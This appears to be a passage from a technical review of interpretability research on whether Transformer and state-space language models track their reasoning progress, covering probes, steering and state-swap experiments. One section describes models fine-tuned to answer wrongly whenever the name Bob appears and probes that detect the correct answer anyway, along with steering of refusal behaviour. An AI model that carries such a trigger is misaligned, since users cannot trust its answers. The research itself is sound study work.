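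The probes transferred unevenly to new tasks. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the baseline of guessing the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on prompts that asked the model to count up or down beat it in only 2 of 28 cases, and both of those new tasks also involved counting. On its own task, a countdown probe could be within five tokens of the correct value. Predicting the remaining steps almost perfectly on an artificial task is therefore weak evidence about how a probe will perform on other text, which is a reason for caution about results on parity strings.

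The probe's estimate of the remaining tokens also rose when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving GSM8K problems. Across 55 such places, it rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. In one example, it rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. A good indicator should rise at "Wait", since the word often introduces a correction, but the probe may have learned only that a lot of text tends to follow it.

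These results don't cover very long reasoning, because the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens and excluded any that reached the limit. For Llama, that removed about a third of the answers in the dataset of long reasoning problems.

### How far ahead the vectors reach

A model with a plan for the whole text could estimate its remaining length well. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. They fitted small nonlinear networks to predict what came later in the text from single vectors.

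On most tasks, vectors from the start of the reasoning predicted its total length poorly. The exceptions were parity and finding the largest sum of a subsequence, but the paper warns against interpreting these results as planning. In both tasks, the reasoning goes through the input item by item, so its length follows the length of the input, which the model has already read. Noon's parity task has the same shortcut. In a third task, deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the points instead of the size of the input, and the predictions were unreliable.

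Other work is more positive about early estimates. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found, mostly in Qwen models, that a linear probe on the question alone could predict the number of reasoning tokens. The disagreement is partly about how good a prediction has to be. On ordinary questions, the prompt probes of Merzouk and colleagues had 57% to 88% as much error as a constant guess. This shows that the prompt's vector contains some information about length, but far less than a detailed plan.

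Xu and colleagues also used a probe to try to read the final answer early. On parity, with one digit still to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51%. After the last digit, the probability jumped to 97% in the model trained on the task. Any model that counts one digit at a time should show this jump, because the last digit can still flip the result. The jump is not evidence against a progress signal, since a model could represent exactly how many digits remain without representing the answer.

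A single vector rarely holds all the work done so far in a usable form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied vectors from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Only 17% of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer. The rest of the work may be in the cache, which none of the probes in this section reads directly.

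### Signals of correctness

Probes for eventual correctness often work well, but they don't measure progress. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the score for the full trace. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Because the signal is almost as strong after one step as at the end, it cannot show how far the reasoning has got. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal, so the paper does not claim that the model uses it.

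Such probes also miss some failures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a correctness probe overlooked failures caused by gaps in a model's capability more often than it overlooked near misses.

A probe for the answer itself comes closer to what a waiting user wants to know. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) stopped models as soon as a probe was 95% confident of the answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. For many of these questions, the answer was apparently settled when progress measured in tokens was only about 0.3. On parity, by contrast, the answer is not settled until the last digit.

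Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's vectors change from one token to the next. If $h_t^l$ is the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, their score for a trace of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sum_{l} W_{t,l}\, \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert$$

The weights $W_{t,l}$ are larger for layers that differ more from the layer below. In reasoning models, correct traces generally scored higher than incorrect ones, especially in mathematics and science. On MATH-500, the score separated correct from incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 in three Qwen3 models. Ranking the traces from shortest to longest did about as well, at 0.78, 0.71 and 0.70.

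In Qwen3-4B, the score still separated correct from incorrect traces of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length. But it tracks correctness imperfectly. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems, accuracy rose slightly while the score fell steadily. Because the score is an average over a finished trace, it also doesn't estimate how much work remains.

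### Steering the length of reasoning

An experimenter has to change a progress signal to show that a model uses it. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) fitted a linear probe to the last layer of two DeepSeek-R1 models to predict relative position in the reasoning. They call the probe's weights a "thinking progress vector". The predicted position rose through the text and often dropped when a model started to check its work by another method.

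A GRU that read the vectors in order gave smoother predictions and still worked when moved from MATH-500 to GSM8K without retraining. But a GRU can count the tokens it has read, so its smoothly rising predictions are weak evidence about what the Transformer represents. The paper mainly compares the linear probe with more complex probes, and this comparison cannot show whether any of them predicts progress better than token position alone.

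Eisenstadt and colleagues then added the progress vector at every token to make the models finish sooner. With a limit of 512 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 100 of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 36 without steering. At 2,048 tokens, steering raised the number solved only from 278 to 284, while asking for a concise answer instead raised it to 316. Adding strong steering to that request reduced correct answers to 300 and raised wrong ones from 5 to 37.

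The models clearly wrote less, but this doesn't show that they consult an estimate of progress. The researchers changed the vector after all the attention layers, where little remains except the map to token scores. If $W$ is that map, $h$ the vector, $\theta$ the progress vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the steering, then

$$W(h + \alpha\theta) = Wh + \alpha W\theta$$

The second term is the same at every token position, so apart from the effect of any final normalisation, the edit gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. If it raises the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, or lowers the score of "Wait", the text gets shorter even if no part of the model uses the progress estimate.

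Edits at earlier layers leave more layers to process the change. Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction at layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Average output length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the edit. At layers 8 and 16, the effect was erratic, and stronger edits often damaged the text or made it run to the length limit. They did not test random directions of the same size, and they note that steering cannot show whether the model normally uses the signal.

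Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, found a direction for reasoning length without a probe by subtracting the average vector for GSM8K traces with fewer than 100 reasoning tokens from the average for traces with more than 1,000. Adding this direction across all layers lengthened the reasoning of three models, and subtracting it shortened their reasoning and made their answers less accurate. On GSM8K, longer reasoning improved accuracy by about 10% in an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced it by about 10% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

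ThinkEdit traced much of the short reasoning to about 2% of the attention heads, mostly in the middle layers. Editing the output weights of those heads raised accuracy on short reasoning by 5.4%. This is good evidence that specific heads influence how long a Transformer reasons. But the activation direction used to find them comes from averages over whole traces, so it distinguishes long traces from short ones, not the beginning of a trace from its end. The direction could also reflect a habit of checking more often.

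*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* likewise found a direction whose size affects the number of reasoning tokens, and suggests that the direction may work by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Many of these edits may work the same way.

A more convincing test would set the estimate to a specific value, such as 200 tokens, and check whether the model stops about 200 tokens later with its reasoning intact. Dräger did the equivalent for small recurrent networks, but none of these studies did it for a released Transformer.

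### Do Transformers lack a progress signal?

The table applies the four tests from the start of this report to each signal. Steering appears in the last column because it is the only evidence in these studies of whether the model uses the signal.

| Signal | Decodable | Better than position | New lengths and tasks | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-bin probes | Yes | Usually, against simple length rules | Weaker on long traces | No test |
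| Written estimates | Yes, after training | In one or two of six models on mathematics | Worse than length rules on puzzles | No test |
| Remaining-token probes | Yes | In 13 of 20 cases, against a countdown | Partial transfer, short answers only | Steering changes length, use not shown |
| Early prediction of total length | Poorly on most tasks | Input length explains the best cases | No | No test |
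| Thinking progress vector | Yes | No test | Transfers between mathematics datasets | Steering changes length, use not shown |
| Correctness and hidden-state change | Yes, for correctness | Not a measure of progress | Not a measure of progress | Not a measure of progress |

Several released Transformers contain linearly readable information about how much text remains, and part of it goes beyond a countdown from the prompt, so the claim that Transformers hold no internal progress signal is too strong. Noon's suggestion that Transformers depend on surface cues is harder to rule out, because the jump at "Wait" could be a response to such a cue. No experiment has shown that a released Transformer uses its estimate to decide when to stop.

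These studies probed only Transformers for progress or length, so they cannot show whether an SSM would do better. As with Noon's experiment, a fair comparison would need the same probes and baselines for both architectures, but it would also need to measure each model's continuation spread. A model with less random variation in length has less noisy labels, which alone could make its progress signal seem better. The spread was more than twice as large in Qwen3-0.6B as in Qwen3-4B.

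## Observation: what has been read from released state-space and hybrid models

The progress and length probes described so far for released models were all applied to Transformers. The studies of released SSMs and hybrids below cover other topics, such as how a model recalls a fact or looks up a word, and none trains a probe for progress or remaining length. They do show some of what a trained recurrent state holds and whether the model uses it, and two report models that fail to finish.

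### Which current models use recurrent layers

Several large open-weight models now have more recurrent layers than attention layers.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 (gated DeltaNet) | 16 |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1B and 7B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 |

The first row comes from Kimi's model card, the second from Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, and the other two from Zeng, Feng and Chen's *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), which also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-H as a hybrid. Sheffield and colleagues found the serial depth of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, somewhat concerning. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was released in November 2026 and keeps all 69 recurrent layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the other 24 layers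 now attend to at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, which a small learned component selects.

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four layers use the gated delta rule. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen team, compares this design with a pure Transformer at 25 billion parameters. The hybrid did better on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8%, compared with the Transformer's 49.9%. The hybrid's write gate $\beta$ stays below 1, as in earlier Qwen hybrids, so a single update cannot flip or swap what the state holds.

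Most of the interpretability studies use models with a fixed-size state and no attention, such as Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV. The role of the state is easier to isolate in these models because the answer cannot come from attention. But the models have at most about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest hybrids.

### A timestep that needs no probe

Mamba computes one potentially useful quantity that a researcher can read without training a probe. This is the step size $\Delta_t$, or timestep, which each layer calculates from the current token's vector $x_t$ before updating its state:

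$$\Delta_t = \log\big(1 + \exp(W_\Delta x_t + b_\Delta)\big)$$

The weights $W_\Delta$ and $b_\Delta$ are fixed after training. If the expression inside the exponential is −4, the timestep is 0.018 and a state number with $A = -1$ keeps 98% of its old content. At 0, the timestep is 0.69 and the number keeps 50%. At 2, the timestep is 2.13 and the number keeps 12%.

The timesteps add up to a kind of clock. The same state number keeps 37% of what it held before after either 100 tokens with timesteps of 0.01 or a single token with a timestep of 1. The clock runs faster at some tokens than at others, and it measures how much of its earlier content the state has lost, not how much work remains.

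In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mamba's timesteps correlate with the time people spend on each word. They averaged the timesteps over the channels of each layer and compared the averages with the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time. The timesteps from the best layer of Mamba-2.8B explained 22% of the variation in reading times. A measure of how improbable each word was under GPT-2, a Transformer, explained 21%.

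Much of this overlaps with what simpler measures explain. In Mamba-130M, a regression on word length, frequency, position and GPT-2's measure explained 53%, and adding the best layer's timesteps raised this to 54%. In a second dataset of eye movements from 180 readers, the best layer's timesteps explained at most 4% on their own.

The timesteps in Mamba-130M also vary with the structure of the text. In most layers they are larger at the start of a sentence, and where a long phrase ends or a new one begins. In layers 16 and 17 they change less at sentence boundaries and shrink as the story goes on. These two layers also matched the story reading times best. If readers speed up as they get further into a story, position alone could explain part of that match.

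Yamamoto and colleagues then switched off the state of one layer at a time and asked the model to repeat a six-digit number from the start of a long text. Without layer 17's state, accuracy was zero even at 600 tokens. The model seems to need this layer to carry information over long distances, although it may need the layer to process text in general.

A timestep that shrinks through a story tracks position, so it would not yet pass the second test for a progress indicator. A better experiment would use reasoning text and hold the token position fixed. The timestep in early layers could also miss the end of a reasoning step, for the reason Yarden and colleagues found in their phone-book task.

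### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

Some methods for reading and steering Transformers also work on recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The first method steers a model towards a behaviour, such as refusing requests. The researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors for answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added the difference while the model ran. The results did not support their expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because their state is compressed. In Mamba-2.8B, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in a Transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded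 less than Llama 2 but more consistently.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked in both Mamba and RWKV, but steering the state and the residual stream together had only slightly more effect than steering just one. They suggest that a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

A single edit to the state can also have a lasting effect. In one example, the researchers took the difference between RWKV's states for the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. One sample does not show how reliable this is, but the same method could test a progress signal. An experimenter could add the difference between late and early states in a solution and see whether the model finishes sooner. As with Transformers,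 they would have to rule out that the edit only raises the end token's score.

The second method fits a linear map at each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. These predictions improved steadily with depth in the recurrent models, as they do in Transformers. The method might miss a progress signal that does not affect the next token.

The third method is to probe for the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions without the name and tested them on hard questions with it. A logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the matching Transformer, while a simpler probe based on averages reached 0.78 and 0.75. All these probes used the residual stream, so Mamba's small lead is not evidence that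 the recurrent state is easier to read.

### How a fact reaches the last token

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to bring information about Beats Music to the last token. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) traced this route in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The output of an SSM layer is a weighted sum over past tokens, as in attention, so they could delete the contribution of one token to another without changing the rest. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time, using 672 facts that every model had completed correctly.

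In both architectures, blocking information from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. The words expressing the relation ("is owned by") mattered mainly in the early layers of GPT-2 and the late layers of the SSMs.

Cutting off the third of SSM channels whose content decays most slowly did about as much damage as cutting off all of them, while cutting off the fastest third had little effect. Facts therefore pass mainly through the slow channels. A progress signal that has to last for thousands of tokens would probably need slow channels too, so they would be a sensible place to start probing.

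In the original Mamba, deleting the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues do not explain this. The result suggests that a deletion can do more than remove information, which is a reason for caution about the method.

### Does Mamba have an information bottleneck?

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a bottleneck at layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M, where most information passes through a few directions. Such a bottleneck would be an obvious target for a probe. In their conference slides, Mohan and colleagues place it between 83% and 90% of the way through five Mamba models and trace it to the bias $b_\Delta$ in the timestep formula. Amplifying activations at the bottleneck improved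 performance by an average of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks.

The evidence for a *narrow* bottleneck is weak. The method selected 668 of 768 directions (87%) and multiplied them by 2 or 5, which is close to scaling the whole layer. The entropy measure is also hard to interpret, because the paper treats a spike in entropy at layer 20 as the sign of the bottleneck, while the slides describe high entropy as diverse information flow and low entropy as a bottleneck. The improvement may be real without showing that information is concentrated in a few places.

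It is also unclear which tensor was read. The paper calls it the "SSM hidden state", but a vector of 768 numbers cannot be the full recurrent state. Mamba-130M doubles its width of 768 internally and keeps 16 state numbers per channel, which makes 24,576 numbers per layer.

Mohan and colleagues learned features from Mamba's activations that correlate with token position at 0.65, the most relevant figure for a progress probe. Mamba has no position encoding, so this information has to come from how it processes the sequence. The correlation is with the number of elapsed tokens, which a position baseline already uses.

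### How the vectors change from layer to layer

The choice of which layer to probe may matter more in an SSM than in a Transformer. Hoang and colleagues compared each token's vector with its vector one layer later, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Transformers GPT-Neo and Pythia, similarity stayed at about 0.9 or above through most of the network and fell to 0.7 at the end. In Mamba-2, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 for the first 51 of 64 layers, then rose to 0.8. In Mamba, it fell to zero or below at two layers in the middle.

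If these figures describe the residual stream, a probe direction fitted at one layer of a Transformer has a fair chance of working at the next, while in Mamba it probably has to be refitted. But similarities near zero are surprising in a residual stream, because each layer only adds to a running sum. Jiang's warning about Mamba software may apply here, since saving a block's own output instead of the accumulated stream would give much lower similarities. The final normalisation could also cause part of the drop at the end of the Transformers.

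The same study compared the vectors of different tokens within a layer. In the Transformers, these were very similar (about 0.9 in GPT-Neo and 0.7 in Pythia) until they diverged near the end of the network. In the SSMs, they were much less similar (about 0.3 in Mamba-2 and 0.1 in Mamba), although Mamba's converged in the last third of the network. Token vectors were also similar in an untrained GPT-Neo, so the similarity comes from the architecture. In an untrained Mamba-2, the similarity was close to zero.

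A linear probe can still read a progress signal from highly similar vectors, because it can ignore whatever they all share. But high similarity is another reason for caution about summary measures such as the entropy that Noon used.

### In hybrids, recurrence chooses what attention looks up

In a hybrid, attention can retrieve exact details from the cache. Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers determine which details it retrieves. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models a list of eight word pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the partner of one word. The prompt ended with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the models had only one token to produce.

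In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first appears at layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer that follows three recurrent layers. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of those three recurrent layers at the last token from the first run into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question.

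Copying the recurrent state had the same effect. The researchers stopped both runs one token before the end, copied the states of the three layers from the first run into the second, and let the second run process its own last token. The model then answered the first run's question in 99% of cases. Neither copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers nor copying the vector that enters the three layers at the last token had any effect. The state of the three layers therefore holds the word to look up, and the model uses it.

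Attention compares a query with the keys of past tokens, so the recurrent layers could have influenced the query or the keys. Layer 19 selected the right entry for only about half of the prompts when the researchers recomputed the query without the three layers, but it still selected correctly every time when they recomputed the keys without them.

Deleting the same layers' contribution left accuracy at 100%, which would have suggested that they hardly mattered. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer. The result agrees with Jiang's work on deleted directions and suggests that a swap would also be the better test for a progress signal in a hybrid.

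The mechanism carries over between architectures. Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between the models' vectors, then replaced the relevant Mamba-2 layers in Granite with gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen. Granite answered correctly in 92% to 94% of cases, compared with at most 1% when those layers were missing. With the reverse replacement, the smaller Qwen model answered correctly in 95% of cases, but Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 46%.

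In larger models, the information is spread across more layers. Swapping a single group of recurrent layers could not redirect Qwen3.5-27B, but swapping five groups at once did so in 98% of cases. A progress probe or edit confined to one layer could therefore fail in a large hybrid even if the model tracks its progress.

This is good evidence that a released hybrid uses its recurrent state to determine what it does next. However, the state did not have to hold the target for long, because the target word appears again just before the answer. A pointer to the next item also doesn't measure progress, since a model working through a list could represent which entry comes next without representing how many remain.

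### Matched models with and without reasoning text

The lookup task needed no written reasoning. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Transformer with its hybrid counterpart, both with and without reasoning text. They scored only the models' answers and did not read internal values.

In the first task, the prompt gives a table of real exoplanets, along with variables that point to its rows. After a series of swaps between the variables, the model has to name the planet that one of them points to. When the models answered directly, the hybrid did better on easy and moderate problems, but both fell towards chance as the table and the number of swaps grew. Reasoning text made more difference than the architecture, greatly improving both models' results on those harder problems, though both eventually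 declined.

In the second task, particles of equal mass swap velocities when they collide, and the model must choose one particle's final velocity from four options. Without reasoning text, both models scored between 27% and 40% at every difficulty, where guessing gives 25%. With reasoning text, both were almost perfect on short problems, but their scores diverged on longer ones.

| Particles and collisions | Transformer with reasoning | Hybrid with reasoning |
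|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 49% | 93% |
| 64 of each | 3% | 45% |

These scores count an answer as wrong if the scoring program could not read it. At the hardest setting, about 97% of the hybrid's readable answers were correct, so its overall score implies that it gave a readable answer in only about 46% of cases. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to finish with a readable answer, and the same may be true of the Transformer.

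Rawat and colleagues see this as a sign that recurrence helps a model sustain a long chain of steps. The output limit could also explain it. The models could write at most 6,000 tokens, and listing all 64 velocities after each of 64 collisions takes 4,096 numbers, not counting labels or punctuation. A model that writes the full list each time could easily run out of tokens, while one that records only the changes could finish. In theory, a suitable hybrid can write less, and Olmo Hybrid has the extended update rule this requires. The lengths of the reasoning texts would help show whether it did write less.

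The two models may also have been trained differently after pretraining. The hybrid's name includes "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, while the Transformer's does not, which suggests the Transformer went through further stages. Those stages could have changed the length of its outputs. The result is suggestive, as the paper says, but it cannot isolate the effect of recurrence.

### Models that do not stop

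*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports another failure to finish. While designing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen team compared a hybrid whose attention layers encode token positions with one whose attention layers do not. The two were almost equal during pretraining. After post-training, the version without position encodings was substantially more likely to generate text endlessly, so the team kept the encodings.

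Three-quarters of the layers in both versions were recurrent, so the recurrent state alone was evidently not enough to make that version stop reliably. But Raschka notes that Kimi K3 uses no position encodings in any layer, so a hybrid can apparently do without them. A model may write endlessly because it has lost track of how much it has done, or because it has fallen into a repetitive loop even though its internal values contain an accurate estimate.

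The table shows what each study read or changed, and the quantity it measured that comes closest to remaining steps.

| Study | What researchers read or changed | Closest quantity to remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times, Mamba | Timesteps in each layer, and recurrent state switched off in one layer at a time | Position in the sentence and story |
| Steering and probes, Mamba and RWKV | Residual stream, and recurrent state for steering | None |
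| Flow of facts, Mamba and Mamba-2 | One token's contribution to another | None |
| Bottlenecks, Mamba | Activations in the SSM layers | Token position |
| Changes across layers, both families | Token vectors at each layer | None |
| Lookup, Qwen3.5 and Granite | Layer outputs, attention queries and recurrent state | The next item to look up |
| Matched Olmo models | Written answers only | Whether the model gave a readable answer |
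| Position encodings, Qwen | Written output only | How often the model failed to stop |

The reading-time, steering and lookup studies all changed the recurrent state directly, but none trained a probe to read a quantity from it.

### When the text carries the working

Written reasoning gives a model another place to keep its progress, besides the KV cache and the recurrent state. All three persist from one step to the next, but the software can rebuild the cache and the recurrent state from the text, and only a written token can take a result from the last layer back to the first. Rawat and colleagues start from the view that reasoning tokens are a form of computational state and the only thing that persists between steps. These differences give that view some support, though it is too strong if taken literally.

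Kimi K3, a hybrid model, can depend heavily on the text of its earlier reasoning. In an example from its model card, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning and gives the user the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can name them if the software has kept the earlier reasoning. Kimi (2026) warns in its announcement that the output may become "highly unstable" if that reasoning is missing.

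That warning does not show which memory K3 relies on. If the software leaves out the earlier reasoning, it also builds the recurrent state and the cache from the shortened text, so the text, state and cache all lose the same information. Kimi also trained K3 on conversations that kept its earlier reasoning, so a conversation without it differs from its training data.

The same overlap makes progress hard to locate. Suppose a hybrid is adding ten numbers and writes that it has added four. Those words are now in the text, have entries in the cache, and have updated the recurrent state. A probe might read a progress of 0.4 from the recurrent state even though the model determines its next step by attending to the sentence. A good probe score would therefore not show that the model uses the recurrent state to track its progress.

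The swapping method of Zeng and colleagues could separate these possibilities. An experimenter could take two partial solutions of equal length, one nearly finished and one far from finished, and copy only the recurrent states from the first into the second. If the second then stopped early with its text and cache unchanged, the recurrent state would be influencing the decision to stop. If it carried on, the experimenter could copy the cache instead.
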